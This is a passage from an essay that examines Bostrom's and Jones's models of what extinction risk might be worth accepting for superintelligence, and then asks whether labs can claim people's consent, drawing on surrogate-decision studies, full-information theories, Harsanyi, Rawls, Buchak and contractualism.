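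If launching carries a risk *x* that everyone dies, it gives people a 1 − *x* chance of living another 1,400 years on average. Their life expectancy goes up if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than the 40 years they have left now, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Even with a 90% risk, the average would be 140 years, more than three times what people have now.

Bostrom also gives a general version, which allows life to become better as well as longer. Launching raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below:

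1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

- m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which is 1/40 in the example.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life before the launch.
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If life is equally good before and after the launch, the limit is again 97%. If it is twice as good afterward, the limit rises to almost 99%.

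The length of life matters much more. Suppose superintelligence gives us excellent cancer drugs but does nothing about ageing, so people can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40. Then m1 is 1/60, and the limit falls to 33%. Most of the 97% therefore depends on a forecast that AI will defeat ageing and that everyone will get the treatment.

It also depends on treating every year as equally valuable, so that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way, noting that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. In his later models he therefore uses a standard correction from health economics, in which *L* units of life are worth *L* raised to a power below 1. Published estimates of the power typically run from 0.65 to 0.85, and he takes 0.74 as his middle case.

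A little arithmetic applies the same correction to the simplest model. The table shows the highest risk of immediate death worth accepting for someone with 40 years left, depending on how long she would live if the gamble succeeded. The top row follows from Bostrom's formula. This report's author calculated the other two rows from Bostrom's figures, and they do not appear in his paper.

| Value of *L* years | Success gives 60 years | Success gives 80 years | Success gives 1,400 years |
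|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 33% | 50% | 97% |
| *L* to the power 0.74 | 26% | 40% | 93% |
| *L* to the power 0.1 | 4% | 7% | 30% |

With a power of 0.1, which is far outside the range of the published estimates, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.4 times as much as 40. For any power inside that range, the limit for 1,400 years stays between 90% and 95%. But the estimates come from a field that deals with ordinary human lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of 1,400 years.

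The middle column is easier to judge. For example, a woman with 40 years left might be offered a pill that would either double her remaining years or kill her tonight. If the power of 0.74 fits her, she should take the pill even at a 39% risk of death. Plenty of sensible people would refuse at 15%. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk has a power of about 0.15, so the highest risk she would accept for 1,400 years is about 42%. A person with that power and a person with Bostrom's middle value could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to launch it at a 60% risk.

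Bostrom has a good reply to what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life of about seventy years is complete and more years would add little. Old age today often brings pain, loneliness and failing abilities, so more of it may understandably have limited appeal, but superintelligence is supposed to remove those conditions. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. These patients clearly wanted to go on living, but their answers don't show that they would want another thousand years.

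The lab leaders' estimates of the danger, Amodei's 10% to 25% and Christiano's perhaps 20%, are below every limit in the table's right-hand column but well above the first two in the bottom row. So on these estimates, step 3 can be true for people who expect AI to give them centuries more life and would value it, and false for people who expect a couple of extra decades and don't want to gamble for them.

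Bostrom has told critics that the simplest model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Among other things, the model leaves out permanent disempowerment, because it counts only death as a disaster. The general formula assumes that life after a successful launch has positive quality, so it doesn't account for outcomes worse than dying. It also doesn't address the moral question of whether the extra centuries count as rescuing people from death or as giving them a bonus.

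### Now or later?

People could also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer, so a choice between now and never is artificial. The heart patient might wait too if her hospital is getting better at the operation, though she could die while waiting. In his second model, Bostrom includes this trade-off by assuming that safety research reduces the risk of disaster by a fixed fraction each year while people keep dying at the usual rate.

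Suppose the risk today is 20% and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch. Their deaths lower the average chance of survival by about two percentage points, which nearly cancels the gain. Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months.

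In general, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. (A reduction of a tenth each year makes r about 0.105.) In this example, that threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, and the launch then has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, it is best to launch immediately unless safety work reduces the risk by about a fifth or more each year.

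The best delay is short when safety research progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it progresses very slowly, because people die while they wait and get little in return. The model can therefore favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk, as long as safety research is achieving almost nothing. The longest delays come at rates of progress in between, and Bostrom finds that they mostly stay below ten years unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly.

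He then adds several refinements. If people care less about years further away, the distant centuries are a weaker reason to launch soon, so a longer wait makes sense. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay in the 20% example from eight months to just over two and a half years. Giving less weight to each additional year also lengthens the delay, while a better life after the launch usually shortens it.

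Bostrom's most realistic model has two phases. In the first, labs don't yet know how to build AGI, and safety researchers have to work with weaker systems. In the second, a lab has AGI but hasn't released it widely. Bostrom assumes safety work would go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. On that assumption, the best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years once AGI exists, and in many cases also to reach AGI sooner than we otherwise would.

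In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it as they make it safer. The safer the system is, the more likely it is to pass. The lab should launch once the evidence is good enough and keep working until then, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

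The advice to hurry and then pause depends heavily on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom's reasons for expecting it are plausible, but he assumes its size, and nobody can yet measure how quickly researchers would make a real AGI safe. The advice also depends on someone carrying out the pause. One lab could pause alone by using up its lead over its rivals, but Bostrom thinks any lead is currently a few months at most. A lab that quotes him to support moving fast should be able to explain how it will slow down with competitors close behind.

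The short delays also depend on people continuing to die at today's rate. If ordinary medicine cut the annual death rate from 1/40 to 1/200, the best delay in the 20% example would, by Bostrom's formula, be more than 15 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 4%. He agrees that effective anti-ageing drugs would be a reason to wait longer. The effect is smaller in his two-phase model, where he discounts the future and most of the safety progress comes early. He gives no probability that such drugs will arrive without superintelligence, so it is hard to tell how much the possibility should count against launching soon.

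### Money and longer lives

Extra years of life are the main benefit in Bostrom's models. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, began with extra income instead in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and got much more cautious results. In his first model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He asks how long society should keep using it. He also tries a risk of 2% a year, and calls both values "completely made up". He chose them to show how the trade-off works.

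American officials value a life at about $10 million. For someone with 40 years left, that is about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year of life therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10%, so using AI for another year is worth it. As people get richer, however, each year of life becomes more valuable compared with the extra things they could buy. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then costs as much as growth adds.

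How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Jones first uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. On this assumption, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a total extinction risk of about one in three. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain, so society should never turn the AI on.

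Economists often assume that the benefit of extra money falls off faster than this. They measure how fast it falls with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. In Jones's model, with a coefficient of 2 and the yearly risk still at 1%, society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%. When the coefficient is above 1, there is a limit to how well off money can make a person.

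In his second model, all the danger comes at once when society adopts AI, and AI may also lengthen lives. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting in that model. In the column for unlimited wealth, AI immediately makes everyone's consumption infinite. In the last column, consumption grows by 10% a year and life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
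|---|---|---|---|
| Close to logarithmic (1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A cautious person wouldn't accept a 3% risk of extinction even for unlimited wealth, but would accept a risk of about 25% for a second century of life. Jones explains that longer lives and the danger of death are "in the same units". A rich woman has little use for another car, but death would take all her remaining years, and better medicine can give her more of them.

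Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than they seem to. Cautious people should refuse risks as large as those Amodei and Christiano talk about if AI mainly makes people richer, but they might reasonably accept such risks if AI lets them live much longer. For cautious people, step 3 depends less on AI's effect on the economy than on whether it can slow ageing, and we can learn very little about that from today's growth figures.

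Neither the economist nor the philosopher offers these numbers as instructions. Jones says his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. He adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. The model's result depends heavily on the coefficient for risk aversion, so a founder who used his own attitude to risk could honestly conclude that a 30% gamble is good for everyone, when most people's own attitudes would give a limit of 2%.

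The results can also change because of coding errors. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include safety progress and the option of pausing. In August 2025 he announced that an error in his code had affected the results on pauses, and that with the error fixed, pausing was sometimes the best choice after all.

Jones (2025) later applied the same values to a different question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, and the answer is less comfortable for the labs. He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. He estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

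So a gamble can be better for people than no AI at all and still be a bad deal. Suppose the heart patient would be right to accept surgery with a 20% risk of death, but her surgeon could have cut the risk to 15% by buying better equipment and didn't want to spend the money. Telling her that 20% was still worth accepting wouldn't justify that decision. A lab that relies on step 3 has to compare its plan with the safer plans it could have followed, as well as with never building the technology.

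### Grandchildren and the human race

Most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. If only his own years count, a man of 85 with two years left has an enormous amount to gain from launching superintelligence tomorrow and almost nothing to lose. He may still refuse a 50% risk because he has a six-year-old granddaughter.

Bostrom agrees that an old man might prefer to wait for his grandchildren's sake, but says a young woman might want to hurry for her parents' sake. He thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out, perhaps slightly favoring waiting if we give extra weight to the people who are worst off. This seems a fair reply about living relatives, though he has no data on how strongly people feel in each direction.

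Bostrom's model doesn't cover people who care whether humanity continues after everyone they know has died. He notes that the risk in the model could stand for the fraction of people who would die, instead of the chance that everyone does. A 97% chance of extinction therefore gets the same score as a plan that is certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, chosen at random, and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. But the plan would leave a few hundred million people who could have children and rebuild. Similarly, Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He accepts that many people would disagree, which could justify lower limits on risk.

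When a critic put a version of the 97% case to Bostrom, he replied that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results had the same score. He added that the lottery would leave some people with everything and others with nothing, which is bad in itself on some views about equality. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't address the objection that extinction would leave nobody alive.

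A rough calculation, again this report's and not Bostrom's, shows how much this concern could change his results. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of her own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. In the simplest model, her limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 49%. In the example with a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, her best delay grows from eight months to about seven years. People who care less about humanity's survival would get results closer to Bostrom's.

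Bostrom's main reply is that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it after considering everything. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out what each part implies separately. His earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, and led many readers to think that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He also argues that the person-affecting view is closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

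The first reply is reasonable, and academic philosophers often work this way. The second proves less than he needs. A government that leaves its debts to the next generation treats that generation badly, but it also assumes that generation will exist. Voters can care much more about their own pensions than about people in the year 3000 and still be appalled by a 20% chance that nobody will be alive then.

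Concern for future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's case of unlimited wealth, with risk aversion set at 3, giving more weight to the future lowers the largest acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the limit rises from 27% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. But his model compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If humanity could have the same medicine thirty years later at a much lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay. Jones recognizes that waiting may be better while the risk is still falling, but leaves that option out of his calculations.

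### Not a word about consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for measuring people's well-being and largely ignoring what they want. He counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his own thinking about AI, and he accepts that superintelligence could extend life dramatically if it went well. But if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects that she wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would think you were crazy for asking.

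That is only a guess about other people, and someone shocked by the question could still accept the bet after thinking about it. Häggström anticipates a similar reply from defenders of the bet, that most people are confused about their own preferences and underneath want what Bostrom's models assume. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject taking a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance at very long lives.

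He also objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he takes as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". The word indeed never appears in the paper. He doesn't insist on everyone's agreement, but he thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before the most momentous step in human history.

Häggström is too hard on Bostrom's motives. An author can study whether something would be good for people without also discussing who should decide it, just as a medical journal can publish an operation's survival rates without discussing how patients should consent to it. Häggström worries that the person-affecting perspective works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions the paper makes attractive. But Bostrom clearly states that no particular policy follows, so anyone who cites the paper as a licence to proceed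 has no excuse. However, Bostrom also ends with a practical slogan in favour of moving quickly, and people in the industry will probably remember it better than the caveat.

The omission matters most because Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery, the standard example of something that can be very good for a person but that nobody may do to her without asking. In his version, the patient is "deciding whether to undergo risky surgery". Her decision depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she cares about distant years, and whether she expects a more skilful surgeon to become available. For superintelligence, Bostrom chooses the corresponding numbers himself and applies them to the whole population. He has good reasons for many of his choices, but the people who would bear the risk did not make them.

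A model of this kind still shows that someone who accepts a 10% risk of extinction for herself isn't necessarily mad or suicidal, and that never building superintelligence has downsides that its opponents should count. It also shows which disagreements matter most. Two people arguing about whether the danger is 10% or 15% may be wasting their time if one expects AI to cure ageing and the other doesn't.

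It can establish only that the bet is prudent for a person with certain values, if the forecasts are right. Someone else has to supply those values, and a person may still turn down a prudent bet. The heart patient might agree with every figure her doctor gives her and still put off the operation because her daughter is getting married next month. Another patient might go ahead against the figures because she can't stand the waiting. If the doctor's calculations are correct, he has good advice for both, but neither has agreed to the operation until he asks her and she says yes.

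## Can anyone answer for everyone at risk?

The heart patient can answer for herself while she is awake. If she is unconscious when a decision is needed, her doctor will usually ask her husband. In many countries the husband must say what she would choose if she could, rather than what he would prefer or even what he thinks is best for her. Doctors and lawyers call this standard substituted judgment.

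Step 4 of the argument from mission requires something similar, because it infers that people would agree to the gamble from the claim that it is in their interest. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on medical decisions for children, divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A lab that relies on step 4 is answering the factual question for eight billion people, most of whom could answer it themselves.

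### How well relatives predict

Researchers can test surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, while the patient can still speak. They might ask a woman whether she would want a ventilator if she caught pneumonia after a severe stroke, then separately ask her husband to predict her answer. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies, with 151 imagined scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across almost 20,000 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than other relatives, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

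A score of 68% doesn't prove that surrogates have much insight. If 68 out of 100 patients would refuse the ventilator, a stranger could get the same score by predicting refusal every time. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in calling surrogates "no more reliable than chance", since tossing a coin would get only about half of yes-or-no questions right.

The finding about prior discussion is less certain. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which surrogates' median accuracy was 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another of its studies, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations only made surrogates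 less likely to say they didn't know. If so, talking can make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

Bostrom cited *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) as evidence that old people still want to live. The researchers interviewed 414 patients in four American hospitals. On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was worth 9.7 months in excellent health. Their surrogates expected them to give up more time in exchange for excellent health than they actually would.

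The average error was only about two and a half weeks out of a year, but one surrogate in five was wrong by three months or more in that direction. The patients also differed greatly. Most would give up very little time, while 6% would rather have two weeks or less of excellent health than a whole year in their current health. Patients' ratings of their own quality of life only weakly predicted how much time they would give up. Tsevat and colleagues concluded that neither surrogates nor statistical models could gauge these values accurately, and that doctors should ask the patients.

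Consent requires more than knowing how people would answer in general. A lab's defender could argue that the lab doesn't need to predict each person's answer because the errors might cancel out, as they nearly did among Tsevat's surrogates. An accurate overall estimate would be enough for a hospital deciding how many ventilators to buy. But a surgeon who operates on ten unconscious patients after correctly predicting that seven would agree has still operated on three who would have refused.

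Better prediction might reduce the number of such mistakes. Some bioethicists have proposed an algorithm that infers a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests training a language model on the patient's own records and writings instead. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that researchers have yet to compare AI predictions with those of surrogates. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of past wishes could mislead. In any case, these tools are meant for people who can no longer speak, and it would be very odd to use one on a healthy adult who could be asked directly.

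### What people would choose if they knew everything

The surrogate studies are about presumed consent. Step 4 relies on hypothetical consent, or what people would say if they understood the gamble.

Information can improve our choices. Don Loeb begins *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) with a thirsty person who would no longer want the drink in front of him if he learned that it was poison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage is doomed. Such cases led some philosophers to propose that what is good for a person *is* what she would want if she were fully informed. If they are right, step 4 follows almost automatically from step 3, because saying that the gamble is in someone's interest would mean that her fully informed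 self would choose it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making superintelligence safe, developed the idea on a much larger scale in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to describe what a superintelligence should aim for. He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend wouldn't just hand him box A. Humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what we would want together "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

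Yudkowsky saw that the extrapolation could go wrong, and named three quantities to keep track of:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might develop in several directions that lead to different wishes.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

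If people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly, the AI would act on them. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky also required much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so a warning from our wiser selves could stop a plan even if we couldn't understand the reason.

This is poor support for a lab that wants to launch superintelligence, because the lab needs people to consent. A defender might answer that waiting is also a choice, one that the people who die in the meantime would reject. Even so, a gamble that could eliminate every other option seems clearly to require strong agreement.

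A more serious obstacle is that Yudkowsky didn't want people to use the method on each other. He thought people are bad at extrapolating and too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. A lab's chief executive is in the politician's position. He can't ask a superintelligence to do the extrapolating, because that is the machine he wants permission to build. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky now wants a global ban on advanced AI.

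Other philosophers doubt that a fully informed self could guide us at all. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) starts with choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one. Each life would lead us to value different things, so she asks how we could compare the pleasures and pains of the different people we would become.

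Norlin (1995) reviews her paper and explains its two main objections. The first is that a person may not care what her fully informed self, or "Ideal Advisor", wants for her. For example, a tactless woman may keep telling her friends their faults. Her advisor would need empathy that she lacks to understand what this is like for them, and she might not care about advice based on that empathy. The second objection is that the advisor may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity from the inside, the advisor would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

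Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a related problem about how the advisor would learn what each life is like. If she lived the lives one after another and remembered being a rock star, a village priest's quiet evenings would feel different to her than to a priest who has known nothing else, so she would not learn what they are like for him. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have separate verdicts and no obvious way to combine them. Sobel concludes that the approach is unworkable.

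These objections are strong against an advisor who knows everything, but weaker against one who knows less. People do compare careers and marriages, if only roughly, and Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which a person need only know all that she is capable of knowing. Peter Railton proposed another repair, which Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. It is to ask what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. A fully informed man has no use for a map, but he would want his lost self to have one. Rosati also worries that the theory ties people to the motives they happen to have now. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers this by counting a person's ideals among her motives.

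The modest version is the only one anybody could apply to superintelligence. Nobody knows what it is like to be 900 years old, and a woman who did know might care about things that mean nothing to her now. But an ordinary adult can understand that a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and might otherwise let her live for centuries. However, a timid person may understand all this and still refuse, and she may also wish she were braver. On Beaulieu's account, her informed self would have to consider both the timidity and the wish, and it's unclear whether she would then accept the risk.

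"Fully informed" is also ambiguous. If it includes knowing how the launch will turn out, people are no longer deciding whether to take a risk. Everyone who wanted a longer life would agree to a launch they knew would succeed, and almost nobody would agree to one they knew would kill them. Whether people "would agree" then depends on the outcome, which nobody knows. If "fully informed" means knowing only the odds, people must still decide how much risk to accept.

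### A grandmother and two girls

Even if we knew exactly what each person would choose, we wouldn't have a single answer for everyone. Bostrom agrees that the best date for superintelligence varies between people. Other things being equal, someone who is old, sick, poor or miserable should want it sooner than someone who is young and comfortable, because she has less to lose and may not live to see a later date. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should probably move faster still, though he doesn't address which countries and people would get most of the benefits.

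An example with invented numbers shows what an average can hide. An 80-year-old grandmother lives with her ten-year-old twin granddaughters. A lab can launch superintelligence now, with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or in ten years, with a 5% risk. If the launch succeeds, anyone still alive gets the new medicine. The grandmother has a 40% chance of living another ten years, and we assume the twins will. The table shows each person's chance of getting the medicine.

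| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 80% | 38% |
| Each twin | 80% | 95% |
| Average of the three | 80% | 76% |

Launching now is better on average, but only because the grandmother gains so much. It is worse for the other two people, the twins, because it raises each girl's risk of dying in the launch from 5% to 20%. If the lab said that "people" would agree to launch now, it would be speaking for the grandmother and overruling the twins.

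The grandmother might not agree either, because she loves the twins. In a footnote, Bostrom gives other reasons why people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest. Some people have different beliefs about the danger, and others misunderstand their own interests or say what they think sounds respectable. More information could correct a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't stop the grandmother loving the twins. So step 4 can fail for her even though step 3 is true of her and she fully understands the gamble.

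### Choosing without knowing who you are

Several theories in moral philosophy try to find one fair answer for people whose interests conflict. A well-known approach is to imagine someone choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from her who she is. She can't favour the old or the young, since she might turn out to be either.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a version of this in the 1950s. His chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and imagines living in each person's position with that person's own tastes. Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser would pick whatever gives people the highest average well-being. In the family of three, if getting the medicine is all that matters, she has an 80% chance of getting it from a launch now and a 76% chance from a later one. She therefore chooses to launch now, although two of the three people she might be would object.

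Harsanyi's defenders would say that impartiality requires this. The chooser has given the twins' chances as much weight as the grandmother's. The twins could fairly answer that they never agreed to trade their safety for her chances, and that neither they nor she has an equal chance of being someone else.

The veil of ignorance matters less when everyone has the same prospects and lives or dies together. It is meant to stop people from tailoring the rules to their own position, but if a launch carries a 20% risk of killing each person, the chooser faces that risk whoever she turns out to be, so her choice depends only on her attitude to risk. For Harsanyi, a 20% chance that all three members of the family die together is also no worse than three separate 20% risks, unless they care about what happens to each other or to humanity.

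John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), doesn't tell his choosers how likely they are to end up in any position. He argues that, because they can't calculate an average, they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. Whether this rule forbids any risk of extinction depends on what counts as a position. If a position is a person's prospects, the rule favours launching now, because the worst prospects are those of the grandmother, who has only a 38% chance if the lab waits. If it is how a life actually turns out, the rule favours waiting, because the worst result of launching now is a girl who dies at ten, whereas she would die at twenty if a launch in ten years failed.

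In the real world, some children will die whatever the labs do, so the worst possible life may be equally bad under every plan. When the worst positions tie, Rawls compares the next worst, and so on upward. This version of his rule would presumably reject the launch, because a failure would put every child in the worst position.

Rawls designed his rule for the basic institutions of a society, however, not for single gambles. He thought it made sense when people had no reliable odds, cared little about gaining more than the minimum it guaranteed, and risked an intolerable outcome without it. Nobody has reliable odds for superintelligence, and extinction would be intolerable. But Bostrom would deny that people care little about gaining more than the minimum, since that minimum includes ageing and death.

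Lara Buchak takes a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probability alone would give them. If a gamble has a probability *p* of a good outcome and a bad one otherwise, standard theory values it at

u(bad) + p × [u(good) − u(bad)]

where *u* is how good an outcome is for the person. Buchak replaces *p* with *r(p)*, a function that expresses how the person feels about risk. With *r(p) = p²*, a cautious example that she often uses, an 80% chance of the good outcome counts as only 64%.

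In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak asks which attitude to risk someone should adopt when choosing for people whose attitudes she doesn't know. Buchak's answer is the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. We are similarly cautious with a stranger's savings, since we shouldn't assume he likes to gamble.

Her proposal lowers the acceptable risk, though by less than one might expect. Suppose people have 40 years left and every year counts equally. With the squared function, the highest acceptable risk falls from 50% to 29% for a chance of 80 years, and from 97% to 83% for a chance of 1,400 years. A stricter function would give lower limits, and Buchak doesn't claim that squaring is the most cautious function that is reasonable. This caution doesn't help the twins, either. Launching now and launching later are both gambles between getting the medicine and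 not getting it, so a cautious chooser values both less but ranks them in the same order.

A cautious rule is understandable for a risk that nobody can undo, because a bold person who misses out on a gamble can't complain that someone risked his life without asking. But waiting also harms people, and a man with six months to live and a taste for risk may have good reason to resent a rule that assumes he is timid. Buchak's rule makes an exception when we know that a person has a different attitude to risk, which is another reason to ask people instead of picking an attitude for them.

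### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists reject appeals to an imagined chooser who might be anyone. They hold that an act must be justifiable to each person separately, so the twins are entitled to a justification that doesn't rely on averaging in their grandmother's gains. Johann Frick applies this idea to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), arguing that we should judge each person's complaint by her prospects before the outcome is known.

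In one of Frick's cases, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed limb. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of recovering completely and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so the doctors can expect about a thousand deaths. Frick still thinks they may choose the second, because it offers every child better prospects, and a parent thinking only of her own child would want it. If the doctors knew in advance which thousand children would die, those children would have a far stronger complaint than children who stood to lose the use of a limb.

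Frick's view favors a lab whose gamble really does improve everyone's prospects. On this view, it also doesn't matter whether people die separately or together. If the riskier vaccine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for all million children at once, each child's prospects would be the same, and so would her complaint. No one's complaint gets stronger because everyone else dies too, but extinction is bad in a further way. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity's survival has value in itself. An objection to extinction could rest on that, even when no individual has a complaint about her own prospects.

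When prospects conflict, contractualism may not favour the people one expects. Launching now lowers each twin's chance of getting the medicine by 15 percentage points, while waiting lowers their grandmother's by 42. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints without adding them up, so on these figures alone the grandmother's complaint wins, however many people share the twins' complaint. The twins' best reply is that the complaints are of different kinds. If the launch goes wrong, the lab will have killed them, whereas if the lab waits, their grandmother will die of old age. Philosophers have long disputed how much that difference matters, and the invented percentages can't settle it.

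Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve disagree with Frick about whether good prospects for everyone are enough. In *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013), they argue that if we know we would choose an option after learning all the facts, whatever those facts turned out to be, we should choose it now.

Suppose a doctor can either leave two brothers with a slight limp each, or toss a coin to decide which of them she will cure completely and which will never walk again. Each brother might prefer the toss if a full recovery matters enough to him. But the doctor knows that one of them will lose. If she knew which one, she might reasonably think that his loss outweighed his brother's gain and choose the limps, whether the loser was the elder or the younger. So, on Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, she should choose the limps even though she doesn't know who would lose. Someone who sides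 with Frick could object that, for the sake of a loser nobody can yet identify, the doctor is overriding two people who both want the toss.

Their argument has little force when everyone lives or dies together. With full information, we would want a launch that would succeed for everyone but not one that would kill everyone, so the principle doesn't tell us what to do now, before we know which it would be. The principle would apply to a launch that was sure to make some people much better off and leave others destitute, even if nobody knew in advance who would end up in which group. The argument may therefore be a better objection to how AI's benefits are shared than to the risk of extinction.

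These theories are methods for deciding fairly on people's behalf, and none of them requires anyone's actual answer. A lab would first have to choose one. Harsanyi's method favours an early launch in the family of three, Rawls's can favour or oppose one, and Buchak's tightens the limits without changing the order. If the lab then told the twins that they "would agree", it would be relying on a theory of fairness that the twins might reject.

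### Children and people not yet born

The twins are ten, so the lab couldn't get valid consent from them even if it asked. A surrogate for an unconscious adult can draw on the values she had before she fell ill, but a young child hasn't yet formed settled adult values. Doctors and parents therefore usually ask what is best for the child, and give her views more weight as she grows up.

That standard allows parents to take serious risks. They may agree to a dangerous heart operation for a girl who will otherwise die within a year. A hospital seems much less likely to accept their consent to a treatment that might give a healthy ten-year-old a very long life but has a 20% chance of killing her, especially if a safer version might be ready when she was twenty. Parents would also disagree about whether to take the gamble, and no parent has authority over the neighbours' children.

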